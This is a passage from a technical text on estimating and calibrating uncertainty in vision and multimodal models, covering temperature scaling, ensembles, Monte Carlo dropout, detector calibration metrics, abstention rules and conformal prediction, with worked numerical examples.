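Valdenegro-Toro (2021) argues in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* that vision applications should use only methods that give calibrated epistemic uncertainty, because a user must be able to tell when an image is unlike the training data. He looked at 16 real-world applications, such as fruit-picking robots and pedestrian tracking, and only one used a method that could supply such an estimate. It was a breast cancer screening system whose developers combined three detectors for accuracy and ignored the cases where the detectors disagreed. He also shows that the detector Mask R-CNN can be confident when it is wrong. It labelled a Japanese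 pancake as a bowl and as a pizza, with confidences of 0.73 and 0.78. In a picture that he had converted to grayscale, it labelled plates of food as people, with confidences of 0.77 and 0.81.

The mistakes are real, but 16 applications he chose himself and a handful of pictures cannot show how common they are. His rule also seems too strict for some uses. A factory camera that sees the same products under the same lamps every day may rarely capture an unfamiliar image, and he names the computation required as the biggest barrier to the methods he recommends. For partly hidden objects, users also need more than an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because much of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

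### Temperature scaling

The cheapest way to improve a confidence is to correct it after training. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for this purpose in 2017. It divides all the raw scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit, the ordinary softmax ($T = 1$) gives "cat" a confidence of 0.84. With $T = 2$, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidences become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence in the top label, and one below 1 raises it. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted label and the accuracy do not change.

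To find $T$, engineers set aside labelled images that the network did not train on. They choose the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on these $n$ images:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}$$

where $p_{y_i}$ is the value the model gave to the true label of image $i$. An image adds 0.7 to the sum if the true label had a value of 0.5, and 4.6 if it had 0.01, so confident mistakes are expensive. On average, the total is lowest when the values match the true frequencies. If every held-out image had scores of 3, 1 and 0, and 63% showed cats, 23% dogs and 14% rabbits, the best temperature would be 2. The training images would be a poor choice for this step, because a large network gets nearly all of them right and would appear to deserve its high confidence.

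The search takes a fraction of a second, and the corrected model needs almost no extra computation to run. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also works on models whose confidence is too low. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes two brain-scan networks whose best temperature averaged 0.62, which would raise the confidence for the cat from 0.84 to 0.95. The ECE fell from about 0.066 to 0.020 for one network and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other.

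Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image, so if a model gives an easy image and a hard one the same scores, both still have the same confidence afterwards. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the images the model receives in production, so a temperature fitted on unobstructed objects may be wrong for hidden ones.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

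Platt scaling is older and suits models with two possible answers, such as "person" and "no person". The model has one raw score $z$, and the corrected probability of a person is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Engineers fit $a$ and $b$ on held-out images. The factor $a$ has the same effect as $1/T$, while $b$ raises or lowers all the probabilities. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 without correction and 0.62 with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$. When $a$ is 1, adding $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$, the same form as Elkan's correction for a new base rate. Platt scaling can therefore correct a model that predicts a person too often or too rarely, which temperature scaling cannot do.

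Isotonic regression doesn't assume a fixed formula. It fits a step function that maps each old confidence to a new one, requiring only that a higher old confidence never gets a lower new one. Suppose a model gives 100 held-out answers at each of four confidences, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares of correct answers are 0.55, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.82. The drop from 0.70 to 0.64 breaks the requirement, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their average, 0.67. The other two groups get 0.55 and 0.82. Isotonic regression helps when the calibration error has an irregular shape, but with little data the steps follow chance fluctuations.

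Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on networks with many labels. Matrix scaling, in the last column, extends Platt scaling by letting each new score depend on all the old ones.

| Data and network | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
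| Stanford Cars, 50 layers | 4.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% | No result |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images, and it made calibration worse. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so its success suggests that most of the calibration error in these networks was uniform overconfidence.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. For each image, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities. The networks tend to agree when the training data determine the answer, but their different starting values can lead them to different answers when the data fit more than one.

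Entropy makes it possible to measure this. For a set of probabilities $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two labels, entropy is 0 bits when one label has probability 1, and 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ from $M$ networks, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

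The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the networks' individual predictions. The remainder, $D$, is the disagreement between the networks, which is never negative and is zero when they all give the same probabilities.

Three networks might give the following probabilities for a mountain bike in full view:

| | Mountain bike | Unicycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Network 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
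| Network 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.02 |

For the half-hidden mountain bike that looks much like a unicycle, they might give these:

| | Mountain bike | Unicycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Network 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Network 3 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.30 |

And for a unicycle in full view, after training on very few unicycles:

| | Mountain bike | Unicycle |
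| --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Network 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Network 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The total uncertainty for the mountain bike in full view is only 0.14 bits. The half-hidden bike and the unicycle both have an average prediction of 0.70 to 0.30 and a total uncertainty of 0.88 bits, but the sources of that uncertainty differ, which a single confidence of 0.70 would not show. For the half-hidden bike, nearly all of it comes from the networks' own uncertainty, so it is almost entirely aleatoric. For the unicycle, the networks' own uncertainty averages 0.23 bits and their disagreement adds the other 0.65, so most of it is epistemic.

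The reliability of the split depends on the ensemble. Networks with the same structure and training data can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Their disagreement is then near zero even though the epistemic uncertainty is high. The theoretical dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty also applies to this formula.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train as a single network. It also takes five times as long to process each image, unless the networks run in parallel on extra hardware. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, five run in sequence take 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

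### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Guo and colleagues trace to work by Gal and Ghahramani in 2016, leaves it on. The same image passes through the network perhaps 20 times with different units missing, and the program averages the results. The passes serve as a makeshift ensemble, and the entropy formula applies to them as well. Training takes no more computation than for a single network, but running the model with 20 passes takes 20 times as much as with one.

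Averaging does not guarantee calibration. Since $D$ is never negative, the averaged prediction has at least as much entropy as the individual passes have on average, which helps an overconfident network but harms an underconfident one. The brain-scan networks were underconfident, and with 20 dropout passes their ECE was 0.070 and 0.074, slightly above the 0.066 and 0.072 of a single pass without dropout. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* states that dropout averaging restores calibration, but its own figures show that only the temperature did.

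A second example comes from *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), which tested a network on 600 real and faked images. Averaging 20 dropout passes instead of using one raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.139, but slightly improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, from 0.045 to 0.043. After averaging, the network got 44 images wrong, or 7.3%. Because no confidence exceeds 1, overconfidence can add at most this share of wrong answers, 0.073, to the ECE. At least the remaining 0.066, nearly half of the total, must therefore come from confidences that were too low.

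A temperature can correct this. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that fitting one temperature per network worked about as well as fitting a single one for the whole ensemble. For dropout, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes dividing the scores by the temperature in every pass before averaging.

### Distance and density in feature space

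Single-pass methods try to detect unfamiliar images without running the network repeatedly. Before its final scores, a network describes each image by a feature vector, and images of the same kind usually have similar vectors. After training, engineers record where the training images lie. For label $k$ they compute the average vector $\mu_k$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The distance of a new image with features $f$ from that label is

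$$d_k(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f-\mu_k)}$$

If the smallest of these distances is large, the image resembles nothing in the training data. Density methods also test for this, by fitting a probability distribution to the training vectors and evaluating its density at $f$. A simpler variant measures the distance to the nearest stored training images, much as AnomalyDINO does for patches.

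An example with a single feature shows what measuring the distance to each class's average adds to softmax. Suppose the feature's values centre on 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, both with a typical spread of 1, and a new image has the value 12. A classifier that compares the two labels gives "dog" a confidence of almost exactly 1, because 12 is much nearer to 4 than to 0. But the image is eight spreads away from the average dog, farther than practically any dog in the training data would be, so the distance shows that neither label fits.

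These methods need one pass and a small extra calculation, but their output is not a probability. Valdenegro-Toro notes that in face recognition, distances between feature vectors could serve as a measure of uncertainty, but an uncalibrated one. Engineers can convert distances to probabilities with isotonic regression if they have held-out images that include some unfamiliar ones. A small distance also doesn't prove that the label is right. The image that seems to show a half-hidden mountain bike may lie close to many training images of half-hidden bikes and still show a unicycle. And if the network has learned to ignore the feature that makes an image unusual, the distance will be small despite that feature.

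### The methods on ordinary images

The choice of method depends on the resources available and on whether the source of the uncertainty matters. The table is based on five networks for the ensemble and 20 passes for dropout.

| Method | Training | Passes per image | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | One network | 1 | Calibrated confidence |
| Deep ensemble | Five networks | 5 | Disagreement, and often higher accuracy |
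| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | 20 | An approximate measure of disagreement |
| Distance or density | One network and stored features | 1 | A measure of unfamiliarity |

Temperature scaling is the sensible starting point for images like those in training. It improved calibration the most in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, beat dropout on the brain scans nine years later, and takes almost no extra computation. An engineer with more computing power available should probably choose an ensemble over dropout. *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) summarizes earlier work in similar terms, saying that ensembles give the best uncertainty estimates but need proportionally more computation.

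Valdenegro-Toro would object that correcting a model after training generally does not give high-quality uncertainty. The study he cites tested artificially damaged images, so the objection mainly concerns distribution shift. His requirement that uncertainty be both calibrated and epistemic is still a useful specification, because no single method in the table meets it. Temperature scaling alone gives no epistemic estimate, and an ensemble's average may be badly calibrated. An ensemble with a fitted temperature comes closest.

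### Why detectors are harder to calibrate

A detector's confidence has to account for the location of a box as well as its label, whereas a classifier's covers only the label. A box can have the right label but be in the wrong place, or cover only the visible half of a person when the user needs the whole. Researchers first have to decide when a box counts as correct, and they often require an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

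The number of boxes a detector reports also varies, so *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. Missed objects have no confidence score, so precision does not include them.

The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) compares confidence with precision in $B$ bins:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\, \bigl|\bar{s}_b - \pi_b\bigr|$$

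Here $w_b$ is the share of boxes in bin $b$, $\bar{s}_b$ their average confidence and $\pi_b$ their precision. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced the measure, also sorts the boxes by properties such as their position in the image. Suppose a detector gives every box a confidence of 0.8. Half of the boxes are near the centre, with a precision of 0.9, and half are near the edges, with a precision of 0.7. Sorting by confidence alone gives an error of 0, while sorting by position as well gives 0.1. Later work, such as *Cal-DETR* (2023), often sorts by confidence alone, which can hide errors that depend on position or on how much of the object is visible.

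D-ECE treats a box that just reaches the required overlap the same as a perfect one. The localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) takes the quality of the position into account. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\, \Bigl|\bar{s}_b - \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{j \in T_b} lq_j\Bigr|$$

where $D_b$ contains all boxes in the bin, $T_b$ only the correct ones, and $lq_j$ is the location quality of box $j$, for example its overlap with the true box.

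Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are correct and overlap the true boxes by 0.7 on average. Confidence and precision are both 0.8, so the D-ECE is 0. The average quality over all 100 boxes is 80 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.56, so the LaECE is 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24. A detector cannot score 0 on both measures unless its boxes are perfect, because confidence means something different in each. D-ECE is better suited to deciding whether to brake, where the chance that somebody is there matters most. Gripping an object with a robot arm also requires its position.

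Neither measure counts missed objects. The 100 boxes above give the same two errors whether the images contain 80 people, all of them found, or 200 people, 120 of them missed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a weakness of LaECE, along with the difficulty of choosing the required overlap. A detector can appear better calibrated by leaving out doubtful boxes, so a buyer should also ask for the share of objects found.

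The required overlap can also change which detector looks better. On a standard set of photographs, *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, were similarly calibrated at an overlap of 0.5, but FCOS was much better calibrated at 0.75. It also concludes that modern detectors are poorly calibrated by default. Averaging over bins is another problem, because bins with many boxes dominate the result. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) considers such averages less informative for safety for this reason. One alternative is to give every bin equal weight.

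### Confidence from models that answer in text

A multimodal model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer does not come from a fixed list of labels, so it has no single softmax value. Researchers have three main ways to estimate the model's confidence.

They can use the probabilities of the tokens. For a multiple-choice question, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, apply softmax to the scores of the option letters, which turns the model into an ordinary classifier. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, a common choice is the geometric mean:

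$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \ell_i\Bigr)$$

If confidence is calculated as the geometric mean of token probabilities, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.67. This value also depends on word choice, so a model that splits probability between "bike" and "bicycle" gets a lower confidence even though both are right. Some providers of commercial models do not disclose token probabilities.

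One can also ask the model how confident it is in its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which requests a short answer followed by a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be true. The model generates this number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the token probabilities. A related method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true".

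Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If eight of ten answers are "unicycle" and two are "mountain bike", the agreement is 0.8 by the formula in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). For longer answers, a second language model has to judge which ones mean the same thing. Repeating the question works with any model but multiplies the computation needed.

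Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared all three on twelve freely available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They asked general questions about images and measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also counted the runs needed per question, including the one that produces the answer.

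| Source of confidence | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| True-or-false check of its own answer | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten answers | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

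The models' stated confidence did poorly because it hardly varied. The maximum made up 80.7% of the readable values, whether or not the answer was right, and 9.6% of responses contained no readable value. Larger models did not solve this, but they did get better at the true-or-false check, whose AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest.

The temperature in the table is the same parameter as in temperature scaling, used here to control how varied the generated text is. Dividing scores of 3, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 0.1 gives 30, 10 and 0, so the first option has a probability of almost exactly 1 and the entropy is close to 0 for nearly every answer. A second run at temperature 1 restores the difference between easy and hard questions. Measuring agreement among repeated answers is less useful on multiple-choice questions, where ten answers often had only one or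 two distinct meanings.

Token entropy at temperature 1 therefore looks like the best value for applications that name objects, where the answer is usually a word or two. It scored within 0.01 of the ten-answer method at less than a fifth of the cost.

### How well multimodal models are calibrated

A model can rank its answers well without being calibrated. On MMBench, a set of general questions about images, Dang and colleagues found the following for three of their seven models.

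| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4% | 37.6% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.6% | 9.4% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 6.0% | 0.91 | 0.70 |

All five open models had a lower ECE with token probabilities, while GPT-4o and its smaller version had a lower ECE with stated confidence. Token probabilities ranked the answers better for all seven models, so they are the better guide to which answers are wrong, even for the two GPT-4o models.

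Two of the study's more dramatic figures call for caution. When a response contained no confidence, the researchers entered 50 out of 100. Qwen's accuracy was about 88%, judging by the other published scores, so a model that always left the number out would get an ECE of about 38% from this rule alone. The study also reports a token ECE of 54.9% for GPT-4o on questions about diagrams. Judging by the accompanying scores, GPT-4o answered only about 21% of them correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in reading the answers.

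Low calibration error can also come from a confidence that never changes, as with the model that always answered "cat" with 0.7 confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a small model that stated a confidence of about 0.9 for almost every food photograph. On clear pictures, its stated and token confidences looked equally well calibrated, but their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92 respectively. The model gave only one wrong answer in 100 on these pictures, so the comparison is only an illustration.

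Training can improve stated confidence. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, rewarded a model for right answers and subtracted the squared difference between its confidence $c$ and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the model is right with probability $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$$

which is smallest when $c = q$. With $q = 0.7$, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating 1 costs 0.30, so an honest number pays best.

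The model gives one confidence for what it sees in the image and another for its reasoning. The program combines them with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45 instead of 0.6. The researchers had no labels for whether the model described each image correctly, so as a substitute they hid 80% of the image patches and measured how much the probabilities of the description changed. If they barely change, the description probably depends little on the image. Averaged over 13 sets of questions, the ECE of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.76. The best competing training method reached an ECE of 0.171.

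*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) questions what such training achieves. It varied parts of the written analysis that precedes the stated confidence and measured how much the confidence changed. The visual confidence of Qwen3-VL-8B changed very little in about 64–73% of cases before VL-Calibration training and in about 70–79% after it. The trained model's confidence scores match its accuracy better, but they depend even less on the analysis it has just written. The scores may still depend directly on the image, which would explain the better AUROC, but users should not read them as an assessment of the reasoning shown.

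Written reasoning may also make token probabilities less reliable. Welch et al. (2026) argue in *The Cost of Reasoning* that step-by-step reasoning makes these models overconfident and changes how reliable token-based estimates are. One likely mechanism is that once a model has written that the object is a unicycle, it gives the token "unicycle" a probability near 1, whether or not the conclusion was sound.

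The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Recalibration was not enough for the models that Seifi and colleagues tested. After isotonic regression, every kind of confidence had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. The kinds of confidence still differed in how well they ranked the answers, but even the best single method had an average AUROC of 0.74. This means that in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence.

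## Abstaining, handing over and giving several answers

A system with an uncertainty estimate can abstain on an image and pass it to a person, another system or a safe default, or it can give several answers, such as "cat or dog". Passing an image to a person takes that person's time, and a list of answers is less useful than the right answer alone, so engineers need rules for when to use either option.

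### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$. If the most likely label has probability $p_{\max}$, answering with it costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average, because that is the chance of being wrong. Abstaining always costs $d$. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p_{\max} > d, \quad \text{which means} \quad p_{\max} < 1-d$$

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as making an error, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9. The half-hidden bicycle, which has a 0.7 probability of being a mountain bike, would go to a person. C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) extends the notation to a penalty for abstaining that varies from image to image.

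The rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $d = 0.2$, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. With only two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile when the penalty $d$ for abstaining is above 0.5.

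The cost $d$ has to include the mistakes of whoever takes over. The volunteers tested by Kassaw and colleagues were wrong about 20% of the mostly hidden objects, so for such images $d$ is at least 0.2 even before counting the person's time. Handing over an image when the model's confidence is 0.75 therefore reduces the expected cost by at most 0.05. It may not reduce it at all, since the images that confuse a model could well be harder than average for people too.

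When some errors are worse than others, the same comparison works with Elkan's costs. For the shape behind the parked van, a needless stop cost 1 and a missed person 1,000. If asking somebody costs 0.2, the cheapest action depends on the probability $p$ that a person is there:

| Probability of a person | Cheapest action |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.0002 | Drive on |
| 0.0002 to 0.8 | Ask |
| Above 0.8 | Brake |

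At the earlier probability of 0.02, the expected loss from asking is about a fifth of that from braking. But this assumes that the answer is right and arrives in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 30 metres from the van, reaches it in about two seconds, so asking is realistic only for a car that has stopped or is moving very slowly.

Chow also assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate whenever confidences are estimated from data. That would exclude every neural network, which seems too strict if somebody has checked the calibration on similar images. But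 the rule does fail when the model is overconfident. If answers given with 0.95 confidence are right only 80% of the time and $d$ is 0.1, the system keeps answering even though the expected loss is twice that of abstaining.

### Acceptance rate and remaining errors

An engineer who cannot put a price on an abstention can still measure what each threshold achieves. The acceptance rate is the share of cases that the system answers itself. For $N$ labelled test images and a threshold $\tau$, it is

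$$A(\tau) = \frac{\text{images with confidence} \ge \tau}{N}$$

and the error rate among accepted cases is

$$E(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{images with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 images. If the system answers only for the 700 images on which the model is most confident, and gets 35 of them wrong, it has an error rate of 5% at an acceptance rate of 70%. The model's remaining 165 errors are among the other 300 images, so it would have been wrong on 55% of them.

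Those 300 images still need an answer. If a person gets 95% of them right, the total is 50 errors in 1,000. If the person gets only 80% right, the total is 95. A supplier who advertises the 5% error rate is reporting only on the easier images, which the system answered itself.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such figures with a perfect ranking, in which every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy $a$, the best possible accuracy at acceptance rate $c$ is

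$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

In the example, a perfect ranking would let the system answer 800 images without an error, so the system's accuracy at 70% acceptance is five points lower than a perfect ranking would give. At 90% acceptance, even a perfect ranking gives only 88.9% accuracy, because 100 of the 900 accepted answers must be wrong.

Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because some of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Rabanser and Papernot list this as one of five sources of the gap. The others are a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small test sets, and practical imperfections such as distribution shift.

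### Ranking and calibration

The acceptance rate and the error rate among accepted images depend on how the confidences rank the images. Calibration depends on the confidence values themselves, so a model can do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the reverse.

Imagine a model that gives each of its 800 right answers a confidence of 0.99 and each of its 200 wrong answers 0.98. It ranks its answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.985 removes every error. But it is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.988 and an accuracy of 0.8, and Chow's rule with $d = 0.1$ would accept all 1,000 answers. Pavlovic's model, which always answers "cat" with the same confidence, is calibrated, but no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

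If a model's confidence is well calibrated, an engineer can compute the threshold for accepting its answers from how harmful an error is compared with a handover. Good ranking, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, reduces the errors at any given acceptance rate. Poor calibration is easier to work around than poor ranking, because the engineer can still find a suitable threshold by trial on labelled held-out images. With poor ranking, every threshold either lets many errors through or hands over many cases that the model had right.

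The usual corrections for calibration do little to improve the ranking of images by confidence. Isotonic regression keeps the images in the same order, apart from new ties. Temperature scaling can reverse the order when there are more than two labels. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence for an image with scores of 3, 2 and −10 from 0.73 to 0.62. The same change lowers the confidence for an image with scores of 3, 1 and 1 from 0.79 to 0.58, so it falls below the first image.

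Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error of each but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging the networks' predictions changes which images receive low confidence. An engineer who plans to use abstention therefore has a better reason to use an ensemble than one who only wants calibrated confidences. In further tests, the distance from a perfect ranking grew as the images were distorted more strongly.

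### Conformal prediction

Abstention leaves the user with one answer or none. For an animal half hidden behind a fence, "a cat or a dog" may be more useful than either. Conformal prediction produces such sets of labels and controls their coverage, which is how often they contain the right label. The split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2002 according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), works with any trained classifier:

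1. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled images that the model did not train on, and choose a tolerable failure rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1.
2. For each image they compute a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is $s = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the true label.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the score limit $q$.
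4. For a new image, the program computes $1 - p_y$ for every possible label $y$ and puts each label with a score of at most $q$ into the set.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the limit is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. For a partly hidden animal, the model gives "cat" 0.45, "dog" 0.30 and "fox" 0.15, and the other labels share the remaining 0.10. The scores of the first three are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, so the set is {cat, dog}. If the model gave "cat" 0.97 for a cat in full view, the set would be {cat}.

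The method guarantees that for a new image $X$ with true label $Y$ and set $C(X)$,

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

provided that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. This means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, as when all of them are random draws from the same source. In the example, the score of the new image's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, leaving ties aside. The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the 90 smallest, which happens with a probability of 0.9.

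This argument does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model gets the same coverage but with larger sets, which in the extreme contain every label. The simplest way to satisfy the exchangeability assumption, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is to train the model on data independent of both the calibration images and the new image.

The method is not useful with too few calibration images. With eight images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the set has to contain every label. A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 images. The guarantee is also an average over the possible choices of calibration images. With 99 images and a target of 90%, a particular factory's coverage will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points, and nobody there will know whether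 it is higher or lower.

Exchangeability is easily violated. Calibration pictures taken in June do not represent a camera's view in December, and 99 successive frames of the same van carry little more information than one. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all new images, so it can fail for images of partly hidden objects. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

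### What to do with a set of labels

A system can use the size of the set to decide when to abstain, for instance by accepting images whose set has a single label and handing over the rest. But the guarantee does not apply to the accepted images alone. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right label, as guaranteed. If 600 of the sets have one label and 510 of those are right, the system is wrong on 15% of the images it accepts. The 400 larger sets contain the right label 390 times, which brings the total to 900.

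If every label in a set calls for the same action, the system doesn't need to hand over. For example, a car whose classifier outputs {pedestrian, cyclist} should brake without waiting to find out which it is.

Sets of answers can also help a person who takes over. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment with 450 paid participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often. Conformal sets were smaller on average, and people could judge the model's uncertainty from their size. Participants saw the right answer after each response, feedback that people at work seldom get so promptly, and this may have taught them how far to trust the sets.

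It is less clear how a person should choose within a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a set is not fully defined, whereas a calibrated probability can go straight into a calculation of expected loss. The set {cat, dog}, for example, doesn't show that the model gave "cat" 1.5 times the probability of "dog". According to work the paper cites, sets are best for someone who wants to limit the worst possible outcome. Other users would do better with a screen that shows the probabilities next to the labels, if those probabilities are reliable.

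### Boxes with a guarantee

Conformal prediction can put an interval around each edge of a detector's box. The score for the left edge could be the distance in pixels between the predicted and true edges. If the limit on this score is 12 pixels, the true left edge lies within 12 pixels of the predicted one with the chosen frequency.

Each of a box's four edges has its own interval, and in the worst case the intervals fail on different images. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore divides the tolerable failure rate by four. If each interval fails in at most 2.5% of cases, at least one fails in at most 10%, so the whole box holds in at least 90%. The method can also produce a set of labels. The intervals must then be wide enough for every label in the set, so uncertainty about what an object is also makes its box looser.

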